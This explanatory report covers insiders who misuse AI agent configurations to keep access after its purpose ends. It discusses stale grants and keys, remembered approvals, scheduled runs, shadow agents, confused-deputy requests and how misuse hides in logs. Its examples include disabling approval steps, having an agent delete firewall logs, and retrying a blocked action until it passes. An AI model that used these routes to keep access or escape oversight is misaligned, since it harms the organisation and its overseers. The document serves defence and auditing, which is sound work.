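# Insider misuse of AI agent configurations to keep access beyond its intended end

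## What is an agent configuration, and who can change it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by operating other software. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, while an agent with the right tools can look up the order, issue the refund and send the letter itself. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government cyber-security agencies say that, unlike earlier systems built on language models, agents pursue loosely specified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans.

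An event such as a typed request or an arriving email starts an agent, which then runs in a loop. The model receives its standing instructions, the request and whatever the agent has kept from earlier work, and generates a next step, often a call to a tool. The surrounding software makes that call, presents a credential to the system at the other end, and passes the result back to the model for the next round. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the volunteer security community OWASP, describes the same machinery as three capabilities: planning and reasoning, memory, and tool use. The model's output determines what the agent attempts, but whether the attempt succeeds depends largely on what the credential allows.

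An agent configuration consists of the settings that determine what an agent does and is allowed to do: its instructions, tools, credentials, permissions, schedule, memory, approval rules and logging. Someone who can edit these settings can redirect a trusted system without altering the model or breaking into anything. An insider can edit them to keep access after the reason for it has ended, or to use the agent for things they could not do under their own name.

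### The parts of a configuration

An agent's configuration is seldom stored in one place. *AI Agent Configuration*, by the American research non-profit MITRE, lists four kinds of file: system prompts, tool settings, "skills and workflows" (bundles of instructions, scripts and resources), and deployment settings that control how the agent runs. Permissions are often stored separately, in the organisation's directory of accounts or in the systems the agent uses. Someone who can rewrite the instructions may therefore be unable to change the permissions, and vice versa.

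In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation has an agent approve procurement and correspond with vendors, and gives it access to financial systems, email and contract repositories.

The instructions, or system prompt, are text that the model receives before any request. For the procurement agent, they might set out which purchases count as routine. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists instructions among an agent's core components. According to a summary on Mondaq, they define the agent's role, capabilities and behavioural constraints. A constraint in the instructions is a weaker control than withholding the permission an action requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives.

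Tools connect the model to other software. The procurement agent needs one tool to search contracts, another to send email and another to approve payments. Each tool's settings determine which service it contacts, so changing them can send information to a different service.

Credentials are the keys, tokens and connection strings that the agent presents to those services. MITRE (2026) observes that organisations often keep them in configuration files rather than secure vaults because it is convenient. Anyone who can read such a file may be able to use the credentials to access the services without going through the agent.

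Permissions, or privileges, determine what the agent can read, change or run. They differ from tools in that an email tool lets the agent send mail, while a permission determines whose mailbox it can send from. The agencies give two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

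The schedule sets when the agent runs, including when nobody is at a keyboard. It covers both clock times and events, which security writers call triggers, such as an incoming message, a new document, or a step in another workflow.

An agent's memory is the information it carries over from one session to later ones. People can change this part of the configuration without any editing rights. MITRE notes that users control a model's memory through normal conversation, for instance by asking it to remember a preference. A user who cannot open the system prompt may still be able to leave an instruction that shapes later work. MITRE classifies this as a separate technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", but it can affect the agent's behaviour in much the same way as an edit to its instructions.

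Approval rules specify which actions must wait for a human. MITRE suggests matching them to the stakes, with light oversight for minor repetitive tasks and several approvers from different organisations where the consequences are serious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Logging settings determine which of the agent's activities are recorded. MITRE recommends logging inputs and outputs, intermediate steps, data access, tool use and the agent's identity. Weakening approval rules or logging removes a check on the agent's existing privileges without adding new ones.

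### Where an agent's authority comes from

A person logs in with a password, a passkey or an authenticator app, and then works in a session under their own name. Agents get their authority in other ways, and one agent may combine several.

The tidiest arrangement gives the agent its own non-human identity, which is an account, key or token that software uses to prove who it is. Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's directory service, is a well-documented example. Microsoft explains that each agent identity has a unique identifier and a display name but no password or authenticator app. Microsoft also says in its FAQ that an agent identity can't use the ordinary sign-in pages. A shared template, called the "blueprint", holds the certificate, key or secret instead of the agent identity, and obtains access tokens on the agent's behalf.

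A company might run separate sales agents for North America, South America and start-up customers, all from one blueprint. An administrator can then disable all of them, or withdraw a permission from them, in one action. But anyone who controls the blueprint's credentials can also obtain tokens for all of these agents. OWASP adds that, unlike human logins, non-human identities may lack session-based oversight, which makes misuse of privileges or tokens more likely if nobody manages them carefully.

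With delegated access, a user passes some of their authority to an agent, and one agent can pass authority to another. In Microsoft's system, the resulting token names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor, so a system that records both can distinguish the agent's work from the user's. The user logs in first, but the agent may continue working outside that session. MITRE recommends that an agent representing a user should never hold permissions that the user would not get. OWASP describes how organisations miss that standard when agents inherit excessive permissions from user sessions or service tokens.

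Credentials shared by the maker are the loosest arrangement. The person who builds the agent puts a key or a connected account into the configuration, and everyone who uses the agent works through it. The system at the other end can check that the key is valid, but the key alone does not identify which colleague made the request. Someone with no account in the finance system may be able to get figures from it by asking the agent. The agent can then become a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own higher privileges for someone who lacks them. The shared key may also keep working after its maker has left. This is one form of residual access, meaning access that outlasts the task, approval or job that justified it.

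Some systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft allows an agent to have one as a second account, marked as an AI agent's. This can further blur the distinction between people and agents.

### Who can change what

Five roles recur, although one person may fill several. The maker builds the agent. The platform administrator runs the service that an organisation's agents run on. The agent owner is the named person answerable for an agent, its access and its retirement. Ordinary users give the agent work, and reviewers check its settings, access or actions. Vendors name these roles differently, sometimes confusingly. In Microsoft's documentation, an "owner" is a technical administrator, and the accountable person is a "sponsor".

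| Role | What the person can normally change | Nearest Microsoft role |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Instructions, tools, credentials, schedule and often approval rules and logging | Owner |
| Platform administrator | Permissions and policies across all agents; can disable any of them | Agent ID Administrator |
| Agent owner | Whether the agent continues, and what access to request for it | Sponsor |
| Ordinary user | Their own requests and, in some agents, what the agent remembers | Any account holder, who can view agent identities |
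| Reviewer | Nothing directly; can approve, reject or question | Sponsor, for access reviews |

Microsoft says it aims to separate technical administration from business accountability. Owners can change an agent identity's settings and credentials. Sponsors cannot, but they can disable the identity or delete it reversibly. Every agent identity must have a sponsor when it is created, but an owner is optional. Managers, a third role, can request access for agents that report to them but cannot modify or delete those agents.

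The roles of owner and sponsor are less separate in practice than on an organisation chart. Owners can add or replace sponsors, so the person with technical control can also change who is accountable for the agent. A user who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor by default. Microsoft says that creators often sponsor their own unpublished agents. One employee can therefore build an agent, hold its credentials and decide whether the organisation still needs it. A sponsor can also be a group. Every member then has the sponsor's rights, and no single person may feel responsible.

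In a table of required roles, Microsoft notes that owners can manage their own agents without an administrator role. This is sensible for a busy organisation, because a central team could not approve every small edit. It also means that a list of administrators will not include everyone who can change what an agent does.

### The reference documents

The source closest to the subject is *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings. According to MITRE, malicious changes to a configuration file persist beyond the life of a single agent and affect every agent that shares the file. An adversary may also disable the setting that makes an agent wait for human oversight. The entry refers to "adversaries" throughout and does not distinguish employees from intruders.

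The entry dates from September 2025. In its release notes for that month, *Updates* (2025), MITRE credits the new agent techniques to a collaboration with Zenity, an agent security company. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the joint work. The same release introduced a scale for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In its 2026.07 data, MITRE rates configuration changes "Demonstrated". Some neighbouring techniques, such as sending data out through an agent's tools, are already rated "Realized".

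ATLAS depends on contributions. Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE, reports new techniques, mitigations and case studies from work with industry. The number of entries on a subject therefore reflects what contributors have studied and doesn't show how often attacks happen.

OWASP's document, *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations*, is broader. Its Agentic Security Initiative, led by John Sotiropoulos of the software firm Kainos and Ron F. Del Rosario of SAP, published version 1.1 in December 2025. The document had dozens of contributors, mostly from technology and security companies, and its reviewers included staff of the US standards institute NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It covers 17 threats with countermeasures and illustrates them mainly with invented scenarios, though a few examples come from real events, such as the malicious instruction an attacker inserted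 into Amazon's Q coding agent.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, has the most official standing. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber-security centre wrote it with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is still evolving. They describe ATLAS as focused on the weaknesses of language models, although the catalogue had included agent-specific techniques since September 2025.

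All three documents describe threats and recommend practices, but none measures how often insiders misuse agents. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the organisations behind them draw on one another. Zenity helped MITRE write its agent techniques and has staff among OWASP's core contributors, and the six agencies refer readers to both MITRE and OWASP for threat modelling.

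### Insiders and other causes

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has, or had, authorised access, whatever their motive.

In one scenario from the six agencies, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The insider did not need the right to edit the configuration, because somebody had already given the agent overly broad permissions.

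Convenience and neglect produce that sort of agent. For convenience, someone knowingly took a shortcut and gave the procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction". The organisation then neglected the agent's permissions, assessing them only at initial deployment, so nobody decided that the access should continue and nobody checked. The motive matters a good deal to an employer deciding between dismissal and a tidier process, but much less to the exposure, because a person with a grudge can use access left in place by oversight just as well as access left deliberately.

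This report covers a person's misuse of access that an organisation once granted. It excludes cases where an outsider hijacks an agent, typically by planting instructions in an email or document that the agent reads, and cases where an agent exceeds its orders without anyone prompting it. OWASP calls the second kind "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" and says in its summary that it arises without direct malicious input. But OWASP's longer description of the same threat includes attackers who exploit planted instructions, which suggests that the categories are hard to separate.

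The traces can also look alike, because in each case the log may show only an agent using a permitted tool under its own identity. An investigator who finds that an agent has a privilege nobody approved may have to consider whether an employee, an intruder or the agent itself added it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. Where organisations enforce that rule, the investigator can at least concentrate on who gave the agent its new access.

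## How can access through an agent outlast its purpose?

Organisations usually give an agent access for a particular purpose, such as moving records to a new system or covering a vacant post. The access often outlasts that purpose, and an insider who knows about this residual access can use it until it ends.

### Four end dates

The task ends when someone finishes or abandons it. The person's role ends when whoever made, owned or used the agent changes jobs or leaves. The approval ends when its stated period runs out or the approver withdraws it. The credential ends when it expires, or when an administrator revokes it or removes its permissions. Of the four, only the end of the credential normally stops the agent from working.

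Access through an agent can outlast its purpose partly because different people keep track of the relevant dates. A project lead knows that the work is finished, human resources knows that an employee has moved, and a platform administrator knows which keys still work. Often none of them is required to tell the others.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They use "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work has moved on. For example, a request that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. They point out that token expiry solves only part of this problem, because a token can remain valid after the task is complete or expire halfway through. If it expires too early, the system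 has to ask for permission again without any record of why the agent needed it.

One reason for the mismatch is that access systems have little way to represent a task. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens, describes permissions as scopes, such as reading files. Surapani and colleagues note that such a scope does not include why the files are being read or an instruction to stop when the task is complete.

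Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* distinguishes the lifetime of a credential from the lifetime of the "mission" it serves. Software can renew a token automatically whether or not anybody still wants the job done. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials go on authorising actions after their purpose has ended. The distinction is useful because every technical check can pass during ghost execution. The document is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops digital-identity standards, so it is a proposal and not an agreed standard.

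### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the end of the purpose to effective revocation, or zero if revocation comes first. As a formula:

exposure window = max(0, day of effective revocation − day the purpose ended)

Revocation is "effective" when the access stops working everywhere, which can happen after an administrator removes it on a screen.

Suppose a company gives an agent administrator rights for 14 days to move customer records to a new database. The work finishes on time, but nobody removes the rights. On day 20, the employee who built the agent changes teams. On day 90, the company finds and removes the rights during a quarterly review. The exposure window is 90 − 14 = 76 days.

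| End date | Who usually knows about it | Day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The team doing the work | 14 |
| Approval | The approver | 14 |
| Person's role | Managers and human resources | 20 |
| Credential | The platform administrator | 90 |

For 70 of those 76 days, the maker works in another team. If the maker can still edit the agent, they can direct software that has full control of the customer database, even though they no longer have a reason to access it. The company's process for leavers may not help, because the maker has not left, and closing the maker's account might not disable an agent with its own identity.

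If the migration had finished early, on day 9, the window would have been 81 days, and the approval would still have been in force for the first five. During those days, someone who checked only whether the agent had a current approval would have found nothing wrong. If an administrator had instead withdrawn the rights on day 12, the window would have been zero, but the migration would have stopped two days short of completion. That sort of interruption gives teams a reason to ask for longer grants next time.

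Even effective quarterly reviews leave access open long after many tasks end. If tasks end at random points in a 90-day cycle and the reviewer catches every leftover grant, access lasts an average of 45 days past the end of the task. If the reviewer misses half of the leftover grants at each review, the average rises to 135 days, because each grant survives, on average, one extra cycle.

The length of the window does not show how much harm the access could do. An hour of unneeded control over payroll can matter more than a year of unneeded access to a test database. People can also disagree about when a purpose ended, especially if someone says that a few records still need checking. Bucci argues that justification should govern access and that a fixed duration is a practical way to limit how long a mistake can last. On that view, a grant with nine days left should still end today if nobody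 can say what it is for.

### Grants and keys that stay in place

Each route to residual access can arise by accident or be created deliberately by someone with configuration access. The official guidance illustrates several of these routes with hypothetical scenarios, not reported incidents. Most of the scenarios describe an unspecified attacker rather than an employee.

The migration agent's temporary role is the clearest example. Someone was assigned to grant it by a deadline, but no one was assigned to remove it. Teams also hesitate to take rights away from something that works, since they may not know what now depends on it. A maker who wants to keep the access can avoid asking for its removal or falsely report that the work is unfinished.

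OWASP describes a more active version called "Dynamic Permission Escalation". An attacker manipulates an agent into using temporary administrative privileges, supposedly for troubleshooting, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep the privileges and extract sensitive data. The attack works because a plausible story is enough to raise the agent's privileges and nothing reliably lowers them when the troubleshooting ends. An outsider would have to discover the misconfiguration, but an insider who maintains the agent may already know about it or be able to create it.

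Long-lived keys cause a related problem, because a copied key may work without the agent. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network and security company Cloudflare, Silverlock observes that such keys outlive the work and remain in memory, logs or the settings of the machine that ran it. A 90-day key issued for a ten-minute task is valid for almost 13,000 times as long as the task takes.

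Makers often choose a long-lived key innocently, because they don't want a job to fail overnight when a short-lived one expires. A long-lived key also suits someone who expects to want the access later, and a maker may keep a copy after moving on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that malicious actors can steal keys that are static or shared across several agents. Withdrawing a shared key also stops every agent that relies on it, so a manager who wants to retire one agent may decide to leave the key active.

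### Decisions that systems remember

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something risky, and some reuse that approval to avoid asking repeatedly. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire people and lead them to grant broad, remembered approvals, while too few allow stale authority to continue. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) that approvals stored by production coding agents can outlive the context in which users gave them.

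During testing, a developer might let the migration agent delete duplicate records without asking each time. That approval is sensible while the agent works on a copy of the database, but less so once the team connects it to the live one, even if nobody has changed the approval. Someone who can edit the agent's approval rules could also deliberately broaden a stored approval, or leave it in place after the project in case it proves useful. The original approver would then appear to have agreed to something they never considered.

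Access can also outlast its purpose when a system reuses old permission decisions. When an agent tries to use a tool, a well-designed system checks whether it has permission and returns "allow" or "deny". To avoid repeated checks, some systems check only when the agent starts and keep the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a malicious actor can exploit a stale "allow" decision in such a system to carry out unauthorised actions.

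In their scenario, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. A malicious actor later compromises the component. The agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, so it can use sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request. Poor separation between systems then lets the actor reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

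The attacker in this story comes in through a supplier, but an insider could exploit a stale permission decision just as well if the organisation had withdrawn the agent's rights since start-up. Suppose the migration agent checks its permissions only when it starts, and nobody has restarted it since day 1. The reviewer removes its rights on day 90 and closes the ticket. If the agent next restarts on day 104, effective revocation happens then, and the exposure window is 90 days instead of 76. Whoever decides when the agent restarts, or how often it checks its permissions, has some control over the length of the window.

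Bucci explains that checking authority only at the start of a session was once workable because a person was usually present, and a person who loses authority halfway through a task tends to stop. An autonomous agent continues unless it has been instructed to refer the matter to someone. Bucci also says that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check, though the draft gives no count to support this. Stopping is the safer default, except in uses such as emergency access, where refusing could do more damage than accepting an outdated permission.

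### Work that starts without anyone present

An agent that runs on a schedule can keep using a permission after people have forgotten about it. The team behind the migration might set the agent to compare the old and new databases every night, to catch errors during the changeover. After the changeover nobody needs the comparison, but the schedule continues and the agent keeps reading every customer's record. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs current authority to act on a trigger, and that an action authorised last week may no longer be allowed today.

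A person with configuration access might leave the nightly job running because its output is useful to them. If the agent sends its results to a folder they can still open after changing teams, they keep receiving customer data without logging in to the database. They might also schedule a run for after they leave. Removing their personal account would not cancel that run if the agent runs under its own non-human identity.

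Schedules also make it harder to spot permissions that nobody needs. A reviewer may see that the agent used its access last night and conclude that someone still needs it, but a scheduled run that confirms the access works is only weak evidence that it still has a purpose.

### Access that passes to other agents

An agent can hold privileges that nobody gave it directly. Administrators often assign permissions to groups or roles, and every member receives them. If the migration agent joins the database team's group and the group later gains access to billing data, so does the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list unintended role inheritance among the causes of excessive access. OWASP says that inheritance by agents creates blind spots where people can abuse temporary or inherited privileges.

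Inherited rights also complicate removal. An administrator may revoke the rights that the company granted the agent for the migration but leave the agent in a group that gives it some of the same rights. The agent then keeps those rights despite the revocation. An insider who manages the group, or who can choose which shared role an agent uses, could arrange this on purpose.

The problem extends to sub-agents, which some agents create to handle part of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that operators can't always see the resulting chains of delegation. A main agent may accidentally pass on all the access it holds because that is the easiest way to make the job work. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that only needs to retrieve material for a summary and should not inherit the right to change anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states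 the general rule that an agent delegating a task should grant permission only for the resources the sub-task requires.

That rule limits the breadth of access, but a sub-agent also needs an end date. If it has its own credential, it may keep its access after the main agent is retired. A maker could exploit this by giving a sub-agent separate, longer-lasting access and letting the main agent be retired normally. Banning delegation might not solve the problem. Bucci warns that a ban leads people to share credentials, because they have no proper way to delegate only part of their authority.

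Unregistered agents are even harder to retire, because the organisation doesn't know about them. Surapani and colleagues use "shadow agent" for any assistant, script or automation that can use tools but that the organisation has not registered, assigned to an owner or brought under its rules. Such an agent may run on a shared key or on permissions that an employee passed to it. Many probably start as experiments that turn out to be useful, although the review gives no figures. Surapani and colleagues do suggest that heavy governance leads people to create agents in secret.

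In OWASP's "Shadow Agent Deployment" scenario, an attacker exploits weak access controls to create a deliberately concealed rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials. The agent operates undetected while it sends out data or carries out unauthorised transactions. An insider might not need to exploit weak controls, since creating agents may be part of their job.

The quarterly review in the migration example depends on the reviewer having a list that includes the migration agent. A shadow agent isn't on any such list and has no scheduled review, so its exposure window has no fixed end and lasts until the underlying credential stops working or someone notices the activity. Even then, the company may revoke the key without learning how many agents were using it.

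### Is this only the old service-account problem?

Organisations had access that outlasted its purpose long before they had AI agents. Software uses service accounts to run tasks such as payroll or nightly backups, and administrators have long given these accounts too many rights and then forgotten about them.

Much of this problem is not specific to AI agents. If the company in the example had used an ordinary migration script with the same rights and review, the exposure window would still have been 76 days. Temporary roles, permanent keys, start-up checks, schedules and inherited groups can all cause problems without a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber-security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Bucci also says that the failures in the draft are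 not new.

NIST has started from a similar position in its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which treats software and AI agents together. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as adapting modern identity and access management frameworks to AI agents. This implies that the existing frameworks are a sensible starting point but need changes. The Australian guidance, issued by six agencies, likewise acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents.

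An insider who has copied a credential can do whatever it permits, and it hardly matters whether it came from an agent or a payroll program. The agent makes a difference when the insider can reach only the software. An ordinary script limits that person to the operations its programmer wrote. A forgotten migration script, for example, can migrate records again, which may be harmful but is predictable. An agent with database, email and file tools can combine them in ways nobody planned, within its permissions. The agent's possible actions can also expand over time without anyone releasing new code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. A review process that looks only at code changes would miss this expansion.

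Plain-language instructions make it easier to redirect leftover access. Changing what an agent does may take only a sentence, while changing a script takes some programming skill and, in a careful organisation, a second person's review of the code. New instructions could turn the migration agent towards a different use of the same database while its original approval stays word for word the same. Instructions do not enforce limits on access, as Silverlock also stresses. If the agent's instructions tell it to stop work after day 14, its rights still exist on day 15, and another instruction may be enough to put them back to use.

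Past users can keep influencing an agent through its memory, which a typical service account does not allow. Ding and colleagues describe research in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation. In their example, the agent slowly comes to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase. Something similar could happen at work if a maker spends months telling an agent that certain requests are always fine. When the maker changes teams, an administrator can remove their right to edit the agent, but what they taught it may remain in its memory. If several agents share that memory, the administrator has to correct every copy and every summary made from it.

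Researchers have paid less attention to removing such material than to storing it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on lasting state in agents. Only 72 dealt with authority (what permits a stored item to influence an action) and 27 with rollback (the ability to undo the item's effects). They describe the counts as estimates, and their selection doesn't cover the whole field. Still, the imbalance is large enough that an organisation shouldn't assume its agent platform can reliably remove a permission from an agent's stored state.

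One leftover privilege can affect more systems when agents share settings. A former maker who can still edit a shared configuration file may alter agents created after the maker left the job. A careless change to a shared setting can also spread widely in conventional software, but a file shared by agents may contain instructions, tools and approval rules together. A single edit can then change both what the agents try to do and when they need approval.

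Agents also differ from service accounts in how long their work lasts. Silverlock points out that organisations designed service accounts for long-lived software, while an agent may exist for a single task of a few minutes. A permanent key therefore suits an agent less well, but the end of the task is an obvious point at which to remove its access. A payroll system that runs every month for ten years has no such point. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in selling controls of this kind, and the paper sets out a design instead of measuring results. The reasoning is still sound for agents that run once and finish. It helps much less with an agent that runs for months, takes requests from several teams and has no clear point at which its task is complete.

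## Why is misuse through a trusted agent hard to see, and what makes it visible?

Leftover access does more harm the longer its use goes unnoticed. The target system records people's names next to the actions they take under their own accounts, but it may record only the agent when they work through one. Every entry can then look like routine work by approved software.

### How the person drops out of the record

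Suppose an employee who has no authority to approve payments asks the procurement agent to pay an invoice.

1. The employee types the request into a chat window. The chat service may record the employee's name and words.
2. The model selects the payment tool, and the surrounding software calls it.
3. That software presents the agent's own credential to the finance system.
4. The finance system confirms that the agent may approve payments, and pays.
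5. The finance log now lists the agent, the invoice, the amount and the time.

Every entry is accurate, but nothing in the finance log links to the conversation. An investigator can try to match the two by time, which may work when the agent handles few requests, but not when it handles hundreds an hour.

Misuse is harder to trace to an insider who changes the agent's settings than to one who makes a direct request. If an insider edits the agent's instructions on Monday and the agent acts on them in a scheduled run on Thursday night, there is no request on Thursday. The only trace of the insider is Monday's edit, which is recorded in a different system, the configuration's change history.

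*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also points out that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had made it. If a maker tampers with an agent that colleagues use with delegated access, the logs attribute its actions to them. The paper proposes a credential that names both the person and the agent, like the Microsoft token described earlier. This solves the problem of the payment request, but it doesn't show who edited the agent's instructions.

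Surapani and colleagues consider a call more dangerous when it has a valid credential but can't be traced to a person than when it has no credential, because the valid credential lets it pass every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The sponsor isn't necessarily the person who made the request, so even some of those organisations may not know who did.

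When no person's name is attached to a change, there may also be nobody responsible for it. In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), Dykstra observes that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.

### The confused deputy

The payment in the example went through because the finance system checked the agent's authority to approve it and nobody checked the employee's. This makes the agent a confused deputy. In an example from OWASP, an agent that can query a database doesn't properly check users' input and credentials, so an attacker gets it to run queries that they could not run directly.

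The misuse need not be technical, since asking the agent may be enough if its software never checks the requester's rights. The finance system can't make that check because it receives only the agent's credential. OWASP therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do when it acts for a user, and confirming that the user is authorized to take the requested action.

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows what happens when there is no check, at each payment, on the authority of whoever is behind the request. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent and trust its actions. A malicious actor then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and gains use of the agent's privileges. The actor uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments without setting off any alerts. The audit logs look legitimate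 because a trusted identity carried out every step, and this delays detection. An employee who can already send the agent requests would not need to compromise a tool first.

In the agencies' scenario, an insider asks an update agent for a security patch and has it delete the firewall logs as well. A different check is missing here, a rule that compares the deletion with the agent's purpose or the requester's role, or holds it until a person approves. Such a rule would have stopped the deletion even if the insider had been entitled to request patches.

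The patching case is also harder to investigate because the deleted firewall logs may have held evidence of something else the insider did, whereas the false payments leave entries in the finance log. A record of the request survives only if the organisation keeps the agent's log somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Why unusual behaviour is hard to define

Security teams often look for misuse by learning what is normal for an account and flagging departures from it. This suits a payroll program that does the same thing every month better than it suits an agent, whose behavior is less regular. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may respond differently to apparently identical prompts because of randomness in the model or differences in its context and environment.

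The same problem affects investigations after the event. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. They ran it on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. They warn that the same inputs may not leave the same traces. A detector must therefore either tolerate a wide range of behaviour, which leaves room for misuse, or flag a lot of harmless variation.

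An insider's edits can also distort the baseline. If a detector's baseline comes from a month in which the agent was already copying customer data to the wrong folder every night, the baseline will include that copying as normal behavior.

Misuse is also harder to see because agents' long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge logs. According to the six agencies, much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured. Reviewers may therefore miss the entry that reveals the misuse. Agents may also work faster than people can monitor them, and their tools may operate outside the monitored area.

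Delegation then splits the evidence of misuse. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but omits the first agent and the choice of skill, so an investigator can see which agent made the call but not where the action began. When several agents are involved, there may be no single decisive actor. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for harm spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

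Sometimes the evidence is also split between organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the service an agent harms can see the agent's actions and network traffic, while the model vendor holds the logs that link a session to an account. Neither can easily find the other's evidence, which was a problem in this year's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. An employer investigating its own staff is better placed, because it usually controls the target system and has a contract with the vendor. The paper also notes that human attackers cause similar difficulties, so agents are not inherently more anonymous than people.

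### What a usable record contains

An investigator needs to follow one action from the person who caused it to the change it made. That requires six pieces of information.

| Part of the record | What it should identify | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting person | Who made the request, or who set the schedule or trigger | Whether the agent acted for someone who lacked the privilege |
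| Configuration version | The settings in force at the time, and who last changed them | Whether an edit led to the action |
| Delegation | Each agent that passed on the task, and the authority it passed | Where in the chain the access widened |
| Credential | Which key or token the software used, without the secret itself | Which credential to revoke, and where else someone used it |
| Tool call | The tool, its inputs and its result, including blocked attempts | What the agent tried to do |
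| Effect | What changed in the target system | Whether the attempt worked and what needs reversing |

These details are of little use in six unconnected logs, so each entry should carry a shared identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example log entry for work passed between agents. The entry identifies the whole workflow, the step that called the current one and both agents, and it records the permissions used and the outcome. It has no field for the original human requester or the configuration version. An investigator could use it to trace a task from agent to agent, but would need another record to identify the person who requested the task.

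*SARC* (2026) proposes a record that starts with that person, then lists each agent in the chain, which agent chose the action, which one carried it out, the tool, the authority available at that moment and the rules the system checked. The paper warns against summarizing this as "the agent decided", because that hides whether somebody delegated the decision or the agent made it alone.

Even a detailed log can fail to show whether an action broke a rule if one field is missing. Nian and colleagues show that checking a record against a rule has three possible results: the action complied, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If a rule requires a person's approval before a payment and the log has no approval field, millions of other entries won't show whether the payment complied.

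They also give an example of why failed attempts matter. An agent tries to send an email, and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the content and tries again, and this time a person approves it. If the log contains only the final email, it looks as if nothing was blocked. If the log contains the whole sequence, an investigator can ask whether the second version fixed the problem or only got round the check.

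Logging an agent's actions is unlikely to slow it down seriously. In tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage and privacy are harder problems, since detailed logs of requests include what employees and customers wrote.

Some agents already keep much of the necessary evidence. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores earlier versions of its configuration, definitions of scheduled jobs, a log of each scheduled run, and conversation transcripts that include tool calls. An investigator could use these to date a change and connect it to something the agent did later. But they studied only one version of one product, and most of the files are stored on the machine that runs the agent, so whoever controls that machine may be able to alter them.

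### Keeping agents away from the logs

If an agent can edit logs, anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to edit them too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs. The agent's activity must still be logged, but the software around the agent can do this without giving the agent write access.

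Sardianos and colleagues assume that "the record is produced by the suspects". Their design uses separate recorders to capture events at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation. An agent can't do anything useful without passing through at least one of these points. Its own explanation of why it acted is also recorded, but only as a statement to examine, never as proof of the cause.

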